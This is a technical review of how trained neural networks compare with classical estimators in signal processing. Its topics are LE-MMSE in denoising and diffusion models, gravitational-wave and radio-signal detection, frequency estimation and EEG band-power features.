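Non-local means is a classical denoiser that Buades, Coll and Morel introduced in 2005. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels in the same noisy image, giving more weight to those whose surrounding patches resemble the patch around the original pixel. Nguyen and colleagues point out that LE-MMSE has the same form but takes its patches from the training set.

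Non-local means and LE-MMSE can give different results because they take their patches from different sources. For the input $(0.8, 0.8)$, non-local means returns $(0.8, 0.8)$ because it has no other values to average. LE-MMSE averages clean values from the training set, which moves the output towards those values. Non-local means therefore relies on repetition within the image, while LE-MMSE needs the training set to contain similar patches.

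The earlier paper *A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks* (Zavala-Mondragón, de With and van der Sommen, 2023) compares the parts of a network with classical operations. It describes an encoder whose filters split the image into channels, nonlinear functions that suppress small coefficients, and a decoder that recombines the rest. Wavelet shrinkage, another classical denoiser, has the same three steps with fixed filters. LE-MMSE instead describes the function from input to output, and would apply equally to a network that computed it differently.

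Although the unconstrained estimator is a conditional mean, LE-MMSE generally is not, for any prior distribution over images. The proof uses a property of Gaussian noise, for which the conditional mean satisfies

$$E[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the density of the noisy data. It follows that output $m$ must respond to a small change in input $n$ exactly as output $n$ responds to the same change in input $m$. LE-MMSE breaks this symmetry for almost every training set once patches are wide enough to overlap.

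A signal of four samples shows why. Let the training signal be $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, again with wrap-around, and let the patches be three samples wide. For the input $(1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the equivariant estimator returns $(0.78, 0.10, 0.10, 0.01)$, since the spike is probably at the first sample. LE-MMSE returns $(0.78, 0.10, 0.32, 0.01)$. Its third output is higher because the patch around the third sample leaves out the first sample, which holds the strongest evidence against a spike at the third. A small increase in the second input lowers the third output eleven times as fast as the same increase in the third input lowers the second output. The outputs add up to 1.21, although the training signal contains a single spike of height 1.

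Patches one sample wide are an exception, because the output $(0.77, 0.77)$ in the earlier example is the conditional mean for a prior that sets each sample to 0 or 1 by an independent coin toss. With overlapping patches, each pixel's estimate is a sensible average given its own patch, but no single model of whole images accounts for all the estimates.

### Whether to invert the measurement first

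The networks in this theory take $By$ as input, where $B$ is a fixed matrix. Nguyen and colleagues call a network physics-agnostic if $B$ is the identity, so that it receives the raw measurement $y$, and physics-aware if $B$ approximately undoes $A$. Many engineers apply an approximate inverse first because they assume it makes the network's task easier.

The choice of inverse $B$ hardly matters for the unconstrained estimator, because that estimator compares whole measurements. The local estimator compares patches of $By$, so $B$ determines what each patch contains. A good $B$ makes different patches easy to tell apart without amplifying the noise, but these two aims can conflict.

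For inpainting, the inverse removes the noise inside the missing block and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The physics-aware estimate varied less than the physics-agnostic one over 50 draws of the noise. For deconvolution, the physics-aware estimate varied more. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel passes about 1.4% of the amplitude of the finest vertical stripes, so undoing it multiplies the noise at that frequency by about 70. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a regularised inverse, which limits this amplification but leaves some blur. Without locality, the equivariant estimator for an invertible blur that wraps around at the edges would be the same with or without the inverse.

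### Trained networks compared with the formula

Nguyen and colleagues compared the denoising, inpainting and deconvolution formulas with three kinds of trained network: a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions; a ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts between them; and a PatchMLP, a fully connected network that processes each patch separately. They modified all three to be exactly local and equivariant, with receptive fields 5 to 11 pixels wide and about 4 million weights each. The training images were 10,000 faces, everyday photographs or pictures of clothing, all 32 × 32 pixels. The noise standard deviation ranged from 0 to 1 and was an input to the network, since networks can fail at noise levels absent from their training.

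Agreement was measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the network's output and the formula's. PSNR compares the mean squared difference with the square of the full range of pixel values. The typical difference is 10% of the range at 20 dB, 5.6% at 25 dB and 3.2% at 30 dB.

In the main comparison, which used the U-Net and 5 × 5 patches, agreement was about 25 dB or better at all noise levels on all three tasks. In the wider set of tests, it usually exceeded 20 dB and often exceeded 30 dB. The clearest exception was the PatchMLP on physics-aware deconvolution, where the inverse amplifies the noise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have further biases that help with this task.

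The agreement also held for larger images and for MRI scans of knees with a quarter of the Fourier coefficients. These tests used a ResNet with 11 × 11 patches:

| Task | Noise standard deviation | Agreement on training images (dB) | Agreement on test images (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, 128 × 128 | 0.01 | 32.9 | 28.7 |
| MRI, 128 × 128 | 0.3 | 32.4 | 30.4 |
| Denoising faces, 128 × 128 | 0.05 | 30.1 | 25.0 |
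| Denoising faces, 128 × 128 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| Deconvolving faces, 128 × 128 | 0.05 | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Deconvolving faces, 128 × 128 | 0.5 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

The same PSNR means different things at different noise levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with noise of standard deviation 0.05 has a PSNR of 26 dB against the clean original. A denoiser that did nothing would also score 26 dB, so a PSNR of 25 dB between the outputs of the network and the formula on test images is weak evidence that they compute the same thing. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the noisy image has a PSNR of only 6 dB, so a PSNR of 29 dB between the two outputs is much stronger evidence.

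The network and the formula can also agree closely while both restore the image poorly. In the inpainting test, the missing block was 15 pixels wide, so a network with a 5 × 5 receptive field receives no information about the scene for the block's inner 121 pixels. The best it can do there is return something close to the average colour of that region in the training images, and the formula does the same.

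The network agrees least with the formula on patches unlike anything in the training set, especially at low noise. For example, with training values of 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the formula turns an input of 0.6 into 1, because 1 is the nearer value. But 0.6 is eight standard deviations from 1, so such inputs practically never occur in training, and the training error does not determine the network's output for them.

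Larger patches are rarer, so agreement on test images at low noise falls as the receptive field grows. Agreement improved only slightly when the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images. For a U-Net trained on faces and tested on everyday photographs, agreement stayed above 25 dB at high noise, but at low noise it was about 3 dB lower than on faces.

At low noise, part of the gap between the network and LE-MMSE is in the network's favour. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, whereas LE-MMSE can jump abruptly from one training patch to another. Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the formula by averaging its output over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input. At a noise standard deviation of 0.05, this brought it 1 to 3 dB closer to the network and about 1 dB closer to the true image. The tendency to learn smooth functions is thus a third inductive bias, which the formula lacks.

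The network approximates a search through 10 million patches, in compressed form and much faster. It has about 13% as many weights as its training set has pixel values. It denoised one image in about 4 ms, while the formula took about 0.7 s, or 175 times as long.

### The same formula in diffusion models

The formula first appeared in work on image generation. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and applying a denoiser trained on squared error at each step. If that denoiser were the unconstrained minimiser, the process could only end at a training image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best denoisers under locality and equivariance to explain why real models produce new images. For denoising, LE-MMSE is the local and equivariant estimator from that paper, expressed as an image instead of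 a direction of change. Nguyen and colleagues extend it to any linear measurement.

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set has one all-black and one all-white image. The unconstrained process can generate only those two images, but with 3 × 3 patches it can end at any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of defect in generated images, and Kamb and Ganguli's formula did the same from the same starting noise. The patches are less than about five pixels wide in the final steps, so distant parts of the image become legs independently.

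Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size to each network at each step, and it shrank as generation proceeded. They ran the formula and the network from the same noise and measured $r^2$ between the resulting images, which is 1 when two images match perfectly. The median was between 0.90 and 0.96 for ResNets on four datasets. It fell to 0.77 for a U-Net with attention layers, which let any pixel influence any other, compared with 0.48 for the unconstrained minimiser.

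Equivariance also failed in one case, on centred photographs of faces. The convolutional networks pad the image edges with zeros, and a network can use these zeros to determine the position of any pixel whose receptive field reaches an edge. A U-Net whose receptive field covered the image matched a version of the formula without equivariance better than it matched the equivariant version. A ResNet with a smaller receptive field matched the equivariant version. The U-Net also produced better-structured faces, since eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that dataset.

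### Architecture, data and training as explanations

Nguyen and colleagues altered the U-Net, the ResNet and the PatchMLP to be exactly local and equivariant, and found that they gave similar outputs despite having very different layers. The simplest reading is that architecture and data together determine the estimator, while the internal design hardly matters. The experiment shows what follows from locality and equivariance, but not how closely ordinary networks obey these restrictions.

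*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that ordinary diffusion denoisers depart from the unconstrained minimiser in similar ways, and that averages over training patches match the denoisers better than that minimiser does at all but the highest noise levels. The similarity between denoisers extends to networks with attention, which are not equivariant.

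The formula for these networks is less settled. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, generated 1,000 images from shared starting noise with two standard diffusion networks and several formulas. On small photographs, the two networks matched each other with an $r^2$ of 0.93. Kamb and Ganguli's local and equivariant formula matched one of the networks with an $r^2$ of 0.66, and a Wiener filter, which is a classical linear estimator, did at least as well, at 0.72. The best formula that Niedoba and colleagues found reached 0.76 against the same network, after they had tuned its patches to the outputs of the other.

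In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) give another explanation of why networks do not memorise. They argue that large models avoid copying training images mainly because training ends before copying starts. They trained U-Nets on between 2,048 and 16,384 photographs. The networks produced new images at first and later began to copy training images, and copying began later when the training set was larger. These U-Nets were convolutional too, so convolution alone did not prevent copying. Marion and Wu regard architecture as a complementary explanation, because it limits the functions a network can learn. That limit is tight in Nguyen and colleagues' networks, whose 5 × 5 receptive field prevents them from copying whole images however long training lasts.

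The theory also depends on the loss. A network trained on absolute error instead of squared error learns to output the median of the plausible values. In the two-sample example, the value 1 has probability 0.77, so the median is 1 and the output would be $(1, 1)$. The formula therefore does not describe the many image-restoration networks trained on absolute error or on measures of visual similarity.

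As the training set grows, the formula depends less on particular images. The sum over patches approaches an average over all the patches the image source could produce, and LE-MMSE approaches the conditional mean of a pixel given its noisy patch. If the signal is Gaussian and its statistics do not change with position, that mean is linear, and the network's target is a finite-length Wiener filter. For example, if the signal has variance 1 and a correlation that halves with each step, and the noise is white with variance 1, the filter weights for three-sample patches are 0.125, 0.4375 and 0.125.

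This example also shows that, on some data, a local estimator can be almost as accurate as an unrestricted one. The mean squared error is 0.5 with a patch of one sample, 0.4375 with three and 0.433 with no limit on length, so an unrestricted estimator would give distant samples very little weight. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion networks are local for the same reason. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, relies on neighbourhoods similar to those of deep networks, and they trace this to correlations between nearby pixels. On specialised datasets they found very different patterns, which followed the principal components of the data, so a square patch around each pixel is the wrong assumption for such data.

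## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test whether a network can learn to match a classical method by training it on that method's output, or by comparing its score on simulated data with that of an optimal or standard method. Networks have often matched the classical result in such experiments, but some of their apparent advantages probably came from information that the classical method did not receive.

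### Imitating a classical method

A network with one linear layer can easily learn the DFT, because least squares recovers all the weights of an $N$-point transform exactly from $N$ linearly independent examples. The task is harder for networks with nonlinear units. *Discrete Fourier Transform with Neural Networks* (Akhtar, 2021) treats this problem as an open issue and presents a method for training such networks to approximate the transform.

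A ReLU network can represent the DFT exactly, because $\phi(t) - \phi(-t) = t$, so a pair of ReLU units can pass any number through unchanged. Training may not find such pairs, however. Doubling a signal exactly doubles its DFT, but a trained nonlinear network may follow this rule only approximately, and only for signals about as strong as those in its training data. Akhtar's experiment is therefore useful for studying training, but it gives no reason to replace the exact calculation in software that needs a DFT.

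Nye and Saxe set a stricter target, the fast Fourier transform (FFT) itself. A dense network can output a perfect DFT without containing the FFT, so they penalised nonzero weights during training and required both a low error and a sparse network. Training reached the hand-built solution only from starting weights very close to it. Because the network was linear, they could rule out a shortage of examples as the reason training failed from other starting weights.

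Tax, Purwins and colleagues (2017), in *Utilizing Domain Knowledge in End-to-End Audio Processing*, chose a nonlinear target, the log-mel spectrogram, which is a common input for sound classifiers. Their network has three convolutional layers and about 960,000 weights. The first layer has 512 filters of 1,024 samples and moves in steps of 512 samples, matching the window and step of the target. The other two layers use filters of length 3 and reduce the output to 60 values per frame, one for each mel band.

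The network has to discard phase, because a spectrogram does not depend on where in its cycle a tone starts. ReLU units can do this approximately if several filters share a frequency and are spaced in phase by equal fractions of a cycle. With four such filters, the sum of the ReLU outputs is up to 41% larger at some phases than at others. With eight, the difference is at most 8%. Tax and colleagues' first layer has between eight and nine filters per mel band, although training need not arrange them this way.

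Tax and colleagues trained the network on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of everyday sounds in 50 categories, with librosa's spectrograms as the targets. The outputs looked like slightly smoothed versions of the targets, and the network also generalized to pure tones, speech and music. They then froze the three layers and placed them in front of an existing sound classifier. The classifier was about 53% accurate with the true spectrograms and roughly as accurate with the frozen layers' outputs. The same architecture was less accurate when they trained all of it from random weights on raw audio.

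The randomly initialised network could represent everything the frozen version could, so its lower accuracy came from training. Imitation needs no labels, so any recording can serve as another training example. Tax and colleagues left open whether training these layers further would help. Learnable audio filterbanks are based on the idea that it would.

A network trained to imitate a slow algorithm can also run faster than it. *Digital Signal Analysis based on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fortino, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) tests this on signals from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record the charge released along a particle's track. One network learned to copy peak clipping, which estimates the slowly varying baseline under the pulses, and another to copy Gold deconvolution, which separates overlapping pulses. The training data were 160,000 recorded signals of 512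 samples each. The relative error was below 1% for the baseline and below 6% for the deconvolution, and the whole analysis ran about 65 times faster than before. These errors are measured against the classical algorithms' outputs, not the true charge, so the networks probably copied any bias in the algorithms too.

### Black-hole mergers in Gaussian noise

In detection experiments, a network trains on examples labelled as signal or noise, and the matched filter is only a benchmark. Gabbard, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Matching matched filtering with deep networks for gravitational-wave astronomy*, simulated one-second recordings from a LIGO detector, with 8,192 samples each. Half contained only Gaussian noise, and half also contained the signal from two merging black holes of 5 to 95 solar masses. They whitened the data so the noise had equal power at every frequency.

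Gabbard and colleagues made a separate dataset for each whole-number signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 1 to 10, measured at the output of a perfectly matching filter. Each training set had 400,000 recordings. The network had six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The classical detector was a bank of 8,056 templates, spaced so that no signal would lose more than 3% of its SNR through a poor match.

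Gabbard and colleagues compared the network with the template bank at false alarm probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the curves nearly coincided. The network detected slightly more signals at low SNR and high false alarm probability. The template bank was marginally better at high SNR and low false alarm probability, but they expected more training examples to reduce this gap.

The network's small lead is consistent with theory, because a template bank is not the optimal detector when the waveform is uncertain. The optimal detector averages the likelihood ratio over the possible waveforms. At high SNR one term dominates that average, so the bank loses little by taking only the largest correlation. At low SNR many terms contribute, and a network trained on the right mixture of masses can use them. This would explain the pattern, but Gabbard and colleagues did not test the averaged detector.

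The peak of every signal fell between 0.75 and 0.95 seconds into the recording, and Gabbard and colleagues made the comparison fair by limiting the template search to the same 0.2 seconds. Searching continuous data this way would require analyzing about five recordings per second, so a false alarm probability of 0.001 would produce a false alarm about every three minutes. The experiment shows that the network matched the templates in Gaussian noise, but at false alarm rates far higher than a search of real detector noise can tolerate.

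### Signals that last for days

A spinning neutron star with a slight bulge should emit a weak gravitational wave of almost constant frequency for as long as it spins. Astronomers must combine days or months of data to detect the wave, and they usually do not know its frequency or direction. Dreissigacker, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learning continuous gravitational waves*, tested networks on simulated searches of the whole sky using $10^5$ seconds of data (about a day) and $10^6$ seconds (about 12 days).

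Dreissigacker and colleagues simulated Gaussian noise from one detector and gave ResNets the Fourier transform of the recording as input. For each case, they set the signal strength so that matched filtering would detect 90% of signals at a false alarm probability of 1% in each 0.05 Hz band. They trained about 100 networks from different random starts and kept the best.

The table also gives sensitivity depth, which is the noise level divided by the signal amplitude that a method detects 90% of the time. A larger depth means the method can find weaker signals.

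| Data length and signal frequency | Signals detected by the network | Depth of matched filtering | Depth of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ s, 20 Hz | 88% | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| $10^5$ s, 1,000 Hz | 73% | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| $10^6$ s, 20 Hz | 69% | 29.3 | 21.6 |
| $10^6$ s, 1,000 Hz | 13% | 26.0 | 8.9 |

At 1,000 Hz, ten times as much data increased the depth of matched filtering by a factor of 2.7 but the network's by a factor of only 1.16, because the network was failing to combine the extra data.

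The networks took much less computing time to run. Dreissigacker and colleagues estimated that the longer matched-filter search would take 45,000 days on one processor core, against 196 seconds for a network after ten days of training. But the network only identifies a frequency window, so a matched-filter search must follow up each candidate. Including training and follow-up, the network search would take about 800 days and be much less sensitive than the full matched-filter search.

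Dreissigacker and Prix (2020) added a second detector in *Deep-learning continuous gravitational waves*. With $10^5$ seconds of data, the network was about 7% less sensitive in amplitude than matched filtering at 20 Hz and about 51% less at 1,000 Hz. The gap at high frequency was wider than with one detector, which again suggests the network made poor use of additional data.

The longer search needs far more templates ($3 \times 10^{14}$ against $4 \times 10^{11}$), so the variety of possible signals might have been the obstacle. In *Novel neural-network architecture for continuous gravitational waves*, Joshi and Prix (2023) removed that variety by fixing the frequency and sky position, which leaves only the amplitude, the phase and the star's orientation unknown. Even then, an image-classification network from the 2020 study learned to detect ten-day signals only at 20 Hz. At 100 Hz and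 above, it had learned essentially nothing after 76 hours of training.

Joshi and Prix blame the assumptions built into image networks. The Earth's rotation and orbit shift the frequency of the received wave, so a 1,000 Hz signal from the worst direction spreads over 18.7 millihertz in ten days. A matched filter loses nothing, because its template includes the shifts. An image network begins with small filters that detect local features, but in a long recording no local feature stands out. In a one-day segment, the signal spreads over about 290 frequency bins. If its total SNR were 8, each bin would have an SNR of about 0.5, and the best possible filter seven bins wide would reach only 1.2. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest or average value in each neighbourhood, then discard more of the signal.

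The replacement network has only two convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer with 32 units. Its first filters span 313 frequency bins, wide enough to cover the signal's whole track in one day, and it uses no pooling. After 4 to 32 hours of training, it was as sensitive as matched filtering at two sky positions and five frequencies from 20 to 1,000 Hz. The network could learn the long signals once the first layer's receptive field was wide enough to cover them.

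A classical filter needs little computation to search for one known star, so the result matters mainly as a step towards wide searches. Joshi and Prix (2024), in *Large-kernel convolutional neural networks for wide parameter-space searches of continuous gravitational waves*, extended the design to ten-day searches with unknown frequency and, in some cases, unknown direction. The network has 78 million weights and uses filters of several widths in parallel, because signals in a wide search have different bandwidths. In searches of the whole sky, its detection rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the 2020 network's at 20 Hz and 38 points higher at 1,000 Hz. In searches towards known supernova remnants, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 59.4 points. These gains are relative to another network, and matching the classical filter for one star does not imply matching a full template bank.

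### Radio signals with unknown parameters

Anders, Kothari and Buehrer (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters*, compared networks with classical detectors on three kinds of radio signal: a pure tone; QPSK, which encodes data in four phases of a single carrier; and OFDM, which spreads data over many closely spaced carriers. Each recording had 500 samples, taken at 2.048 MHz. For each kind of signal, the networks were trained on 35,000 recordings of noise alone and 35,000 containing the signal, at SNRs from −30 to 5 dB.

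InceptionTimePlus, a convolutional network with filters of several lengths, was the better of the two learned detectors. Anders and colleagues compared it with an energy detector, which adds up the squared samples, and with Fourier thresholding, which reports a tone when the highest squared DFT coefficient exceeds a fixed fraction of the total power. At a false alarm probability of 1%, the network needed almost 3 dB less SNR than Fourier thresholding to detect the tone, but it was only slightly better than the energy detector on QPSK and did worse than it on OFDM.

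The likely explanation for the tone result is that the network had learned roughly what frequency to expect. Anders and colleagues shifted each signal to near zero frequency, leaving an offset of at most 1 kHz. The DFT of 500 samples has bins $2{,}048{,}000/500 \approx 4.1$ kHz apart, so the tone was always nearest to the zero-frequency bin, and the network could learn this from its examples. Fourier thresholding took the highest peak anywhere in the spectrum, which is the right rule only for a tone of completely unknown frequency.

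A rough calculation shows how much that information is worth. Suppose that noise fills $N$ bins equally and that the detector reports a tone when one bin holds more than a fraction $g$ of the total power. The false alarm probability is approximately

$$N(1-g)^{N-1} \ \text{ if any bin may trigger,} \qquad (1-g)^{N-1} \ \text{ if only the zero bin may.}$$

Anders and colleagues used a low-pass filter with a bandwidth of 40 kHz, which leaves noise in roughly 10 to 20 bins. With 20 bins and a false alarm probability of 1%, $g$ is 0.33 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. To detect half of all tones, the tone's power in its bin must then be about 8.9 times the noise power in that bin in the first case and 4.7 times in the second, a difference of 2.7 dB. With 10 bins the difference is 2.5 dB. In this simplified model, restricting the classical detector to one bin would remove most of the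 network's advantage. Anders and colleagues did not run such a detector, so this explanation is untested.

The result for OFDM probably has the opposite cause, which is that the energy detector had information the network lacked. Before training and testing, Anders and colleagues divided each of the network's recordings by its largest magnitude, so a recording and a copy at twice the amplitude became identical inputs. The energy detector received the original amplitudes and a threshold set for the noise level. A tone keeps its distinctive shape after the division. The OFDM signal, however, had 16 carriers covering 32 kHz, most of the filter's band, and a sum of many independent carriers fluctuates much like Gaussian noise. It differs from noise most clearly in its extra power, which the division removed. In a receiver where the noise level is uncertain, the energy detector would lose part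 of this advantage.

The range of SNRs in training may also have mattered. At −30 dB, the total signal energy in the 500 samples is half the noise variance, so even a matched filter would detect only about 5% of signals. Many of the training examples labelled as signals were therefore practically indistinguishable from noise, and the network learned little from them. Dreissigacker and colleagues, who trained at a strength where matched filtering detects 90% of signals, found that training at a different strength made no significant difference. Theory predicts this for a single known waveform but doesn't guarantee it for a network trained on several possible waveforms, because the best way to combine their correlations changes with the SNR.

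### Estimating several frequencies, or one frequency quickly

The periodogram is the best frequency estimator for one sinusoid at high SNR, but several sinusoids interfere with each other. In a short recording, each produces a main peak and smaller side lobes, the first of which has 22% of the main peak's amplitude. A weak sinusoid can be hidden by the side lobes of a strong one, even without noise.

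Izacard, Mohan and Fernandez-Granda (2019), in *Data-driven Estimation of Sinusoid Frequencies*, trained a single network, DeepFreq, to output a curve with a narrow peak at each true frequency in a signal. Each signal had 50 samples and between one and ten sinusoids, at SNRs from 0 dB upwards. They trained the network for all these noise levels on 200,000 clean signals, adding fresh noise in every pass through the data.

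Izacard and colleagues compared DeepFreq, their deep network for estimating the frequencies of sinusoids, with baselines that included the periodogram; MUSIC, which uses the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix; and CBLasso, which finds a small set of sinusoids by convex optimisation. All the methods were given the true number of sinusoids, and a frequency counted as missed if no estimate lay within half the minimum spacing between frequencies. DeepFreq missed the fewest frequencies at low and medium signal-to-noise ratios, and only CBLasso equalled it at high ones. DeepFreq took 0.042 seconds per signal and CBLasso took 1.71 seconds. In a further test, the methods were not given the number of sinusoids. DeepFreq estimated it with a second network and had the lowest error at every noise level.

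The test signals were generated in the same way as the training signals. Their frequencies were at least 0.02 cycles per sample apart and 0.06 apart on average, and no amplitude was below 0.1. DeepFreq could learn these regularities, which the periodogram does not use. Side lobes are a weakness of the periodogram however the signals are generated, so some of DeepFreq's gain probably does not depend on these regularities. The comparison does not separate the two contributions, and the optimal estimator for this mixture of signals takes too much computation to use as a benchmark.

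For a single sinusoid, the classical method should do better than the network, unless the recording is so short that the usual algorithm performs badly. Di Somma, Carelli and colleagues (2025), in *Fast frequency reconstruction using Deep Learning for event recognition*, worked with GINGERINO, a ring laser in an underground laboratory in Italy. GINGERINO measures rotation from the beat frequency between two laser beams travelling in opposite directions around a square. The beat is normally near 280 Hz, and they wanted to estimate it every 10 milliseconds from 50 samples, which cover fewer than three cycles.

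The first training set was recorded data, but the frequency was nearly the same in every recording, and the network memorised it. The second training set was simulated sinusoids from 100 to 500 Hz with varying phase, amplitude, offset and noise. The final network first removes the noise from the waveform and then estimates its frequency. The baseline was Single Tone, an FFT-based algorithm in the LabVIEW measurement software.

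On simulated signals near 280 Hz, the network's estimates scattered about half as much as Single Tone's. Near 100 Hz, where the window holds one cycle, the network was up to four times as precise as Single Tone. On 200 seconds of GINGERINO data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.7 Hz for the network and 4.7 Hz for Single Tone. The true frequency of the GINGERINO signal is unknown, so this test measures scatter and not error, and some of the scatter may be real variation in the beat.

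In this case the range of training frequencies cannot explain the gain near 280 Hz, because both methods erred by only a few hertz. The baseline was weak instead. For a sinusoid of amplitude $A$ in white noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with $N$ samples at rate $f_s$ and an unknown phase, the Cramér-Rao bound is approximately

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat f) \ge \left(\frac{f_s}{2\pi}\right)^2 \frac{24\,\sigma^2}{A^2 N(N^2-1)}.$$

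With $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.006$, the noise level that best matched the instrument, the smallest possible standard deviation of a frequency estimate is 0.07 Hz. Near 280 Hz, the estimates of one frequency over 100,000 simulated signals spanned 1.4 Hz on average for the network and 2.4 Hz for Single Tone. If the errors are Gaussian, their standard deviations are about 0.16 and 0.27 Hz. The simulations also included phase noise and drifting amplitude, which raise the minimum, but a least-squares fit of a sinusoid, which Di Somma and colleagues did not include, might well have beaten both methods.

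### Prior information and the choice of baseline

In *SignalNet*, Dreifuerst and Heath (2021) directly examined how much a network gains from the statistics of its training data. Each signal contained up to five sinusoids and was 64 samples long, and a simulated receiver rounded the samples to one or three bits. SignalNet estimates the sinusoids in stages. It rebuilds the signal from its estimates and passes the difference between the input and the rebuilt signal to the next stage. They compared its frequency estimates with those of the periodogram, which was computed after a standard correction for the rounding.

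The network consistently had the lower error for two or more sinusoids, usually by several decibels. The periodogram was better for a single sinusoid at SNRs above −4 dB, where its highest peak usually comes from the signal, so prior information about the frequency adds little.

At lower SNRs the prior strongly affects the error. Dreifuerst and Heath drew the frequency of a single sinusoid uniformly between 0 and 0.25 cycles per sample. When noise swamps the signal, the highest peak of a periodogram searched from 0 to 1 lands at a random frequency, and the mean squared error is 0.23, or −6.4 dB. Restricting the search to frequencies below 0.25 reduces the error to 0.010, or −19.8 dB, although the answers are still random. Always guessing 0.125 reduces it further, to −22.8 dB. A network can learn to make that guess without using the signal, and it would appear to beat an unrestricted periodogram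 by 16 dB.

Dreifuerst and Heath recognised this problem and introduced a "learning threshold", the error of the best constant guess. A network that does no better has learned only the distribution of the answers. Their one-bit networks for counting sinusoids never beat the threshold, and their one-bit amplitude estimates did not meaningfully improve on it. The periodogram had a frequency error above the threshold at SNRs below −5 dB.

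The paper's threshold for a single frequency is 1/64, or −18 dB. The variance of a quantity spread uniformly between 0 and 0.25 is $0.25^2/12 = 1/192$, or −22.8 dB. The threshold is therefore almost 5 dB too high, and a network that only just beats it at low SNR may be doing no better than guessing.

Dreifuerst and Heath also tested the network on pairs of frequencies drawn from a uniform distribution instead of the original one, and its performance hardly changed. The network had evidently not relied on the exact spacing of the training frequencies. But they kept the same overall range, so the test does not show how much of the gain at low SNR came from the range.

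A fairer baseline would use the distribution from which the experimenter drew the training examples. For one sinusoid, a program can practically do this by averaging frequency over a fine grid of frequencies, amplitudes and phases, with each point weighted by its likelihood times its prior probability. The result approximates the MMSE estimator for that simulation. For the tone in Anders and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding detector averages the likelihood ratio over offsets within 1 kHz.

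## What trained networks turn out to have learned

Unlike the simulations above, where the experimenters knew the right answer, most networks train on recorded data with only a label as the target, such as "left hand" or a bird species. The label doesn't specify which features to compute. Researchers have examined several such networks to see whether they had learned classical features anyway. The networks often had, at least in outline, but the architecture, the starting weights or the training labels can also produce a resemblance.

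### Band power in brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When a person moves a hand, or imagines moving it, the power of certain brain rhythms changes over the area that controls that hand. A standard pipeline, filter-bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), relies on this effect. It splits the recording into frequency bands and, in each band, computes weighted sums of the electrode signals, with the weights chosen so that the power of each sum differs as much as possible between movements. A simple classifier then uses the logarithm of each sum's power. The pipeline learns the electrode weights from examples, but its designers chose power as the feature.

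*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) compares FBCSP with networks that receive almost raw recordings. The shallow network applies two convolutional layers, squares the result and averages it over time. If the layers learn a band-pass filter and a weighted sum of electrodes, these steps compute band power. The deep network has five convolutional layers and no squaring step, so it would have to learn to compute power.

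Across two datasets, FBCSP identified the movement in 82.1% of trials, the deep network in 84.0% and the shallow one in 83.2%. Without frequencies below 4 Hz, where eye movements could reveal the movement, the figures were 81.9%, 83.1% and 85.3%, respectively. Only the deep network's lead over FBCSP in the first comparison and the shallow network's lead over FBCSP in the second were statistically significant.

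The deep network performed worse than FBCSP without several recent training techniques. To match FBCSP on the data above 4 Hz, it also needed training on many overlapping windows from each trial. These windows contain the same rhythm at different phases but with nearly the same power, so this training method itself steers a network towards using power.

Schirrmeister and colleagues inspected the deep network by correlating each unit's output with the strength of a frequency band inside the unit's receptive field. Even random filters respond more strongly to a stronger rhythm, so they compared these correlations with those in an untrained network. The difference grew from layer to layer, and its pattern over the scalp came to resemble the power changes that accompany the movements being decoded.

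A unit's output can correlate with band power even if the network does not use band power, so Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested how changes to the input affected the network's predictions. They randomly altered the amplitudes of a trial's Fourier transform, kept the phases, and transformed the result back into a signal. Over many repetitions, they correlated the amplitude changes with the changes in the predictions to find which frequencies influence the output. The correlation peaked in the alpha band (7–13 Hz), the beta band (13–30 Hz) and the high-gamma range (roughly 70–90 Hz). The accuracy of common spatial patterns peaked in similar frequency ranges.

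These maps describe the network rather than the brain. The network raised its prediction of "right hand" when alpha power increased at electrodes on the right of the head. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that this does not necessarily mean alpha power rises there during the movement. The network may be using those electrodes to subtract noise common to both sides of the head.

Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017), in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, applied the perturbation method to each layer of the same architecture. They also shifted the phase of one frequency at a time, by the same amount at every electrode, and measured how much each filter's output changed. Early layers responded mainly to phase and later layers to amplitude. Sensitivity to phase vanished in layer 2 for high gamma, in layer 3 for beta and in layer 4 for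 alpha.

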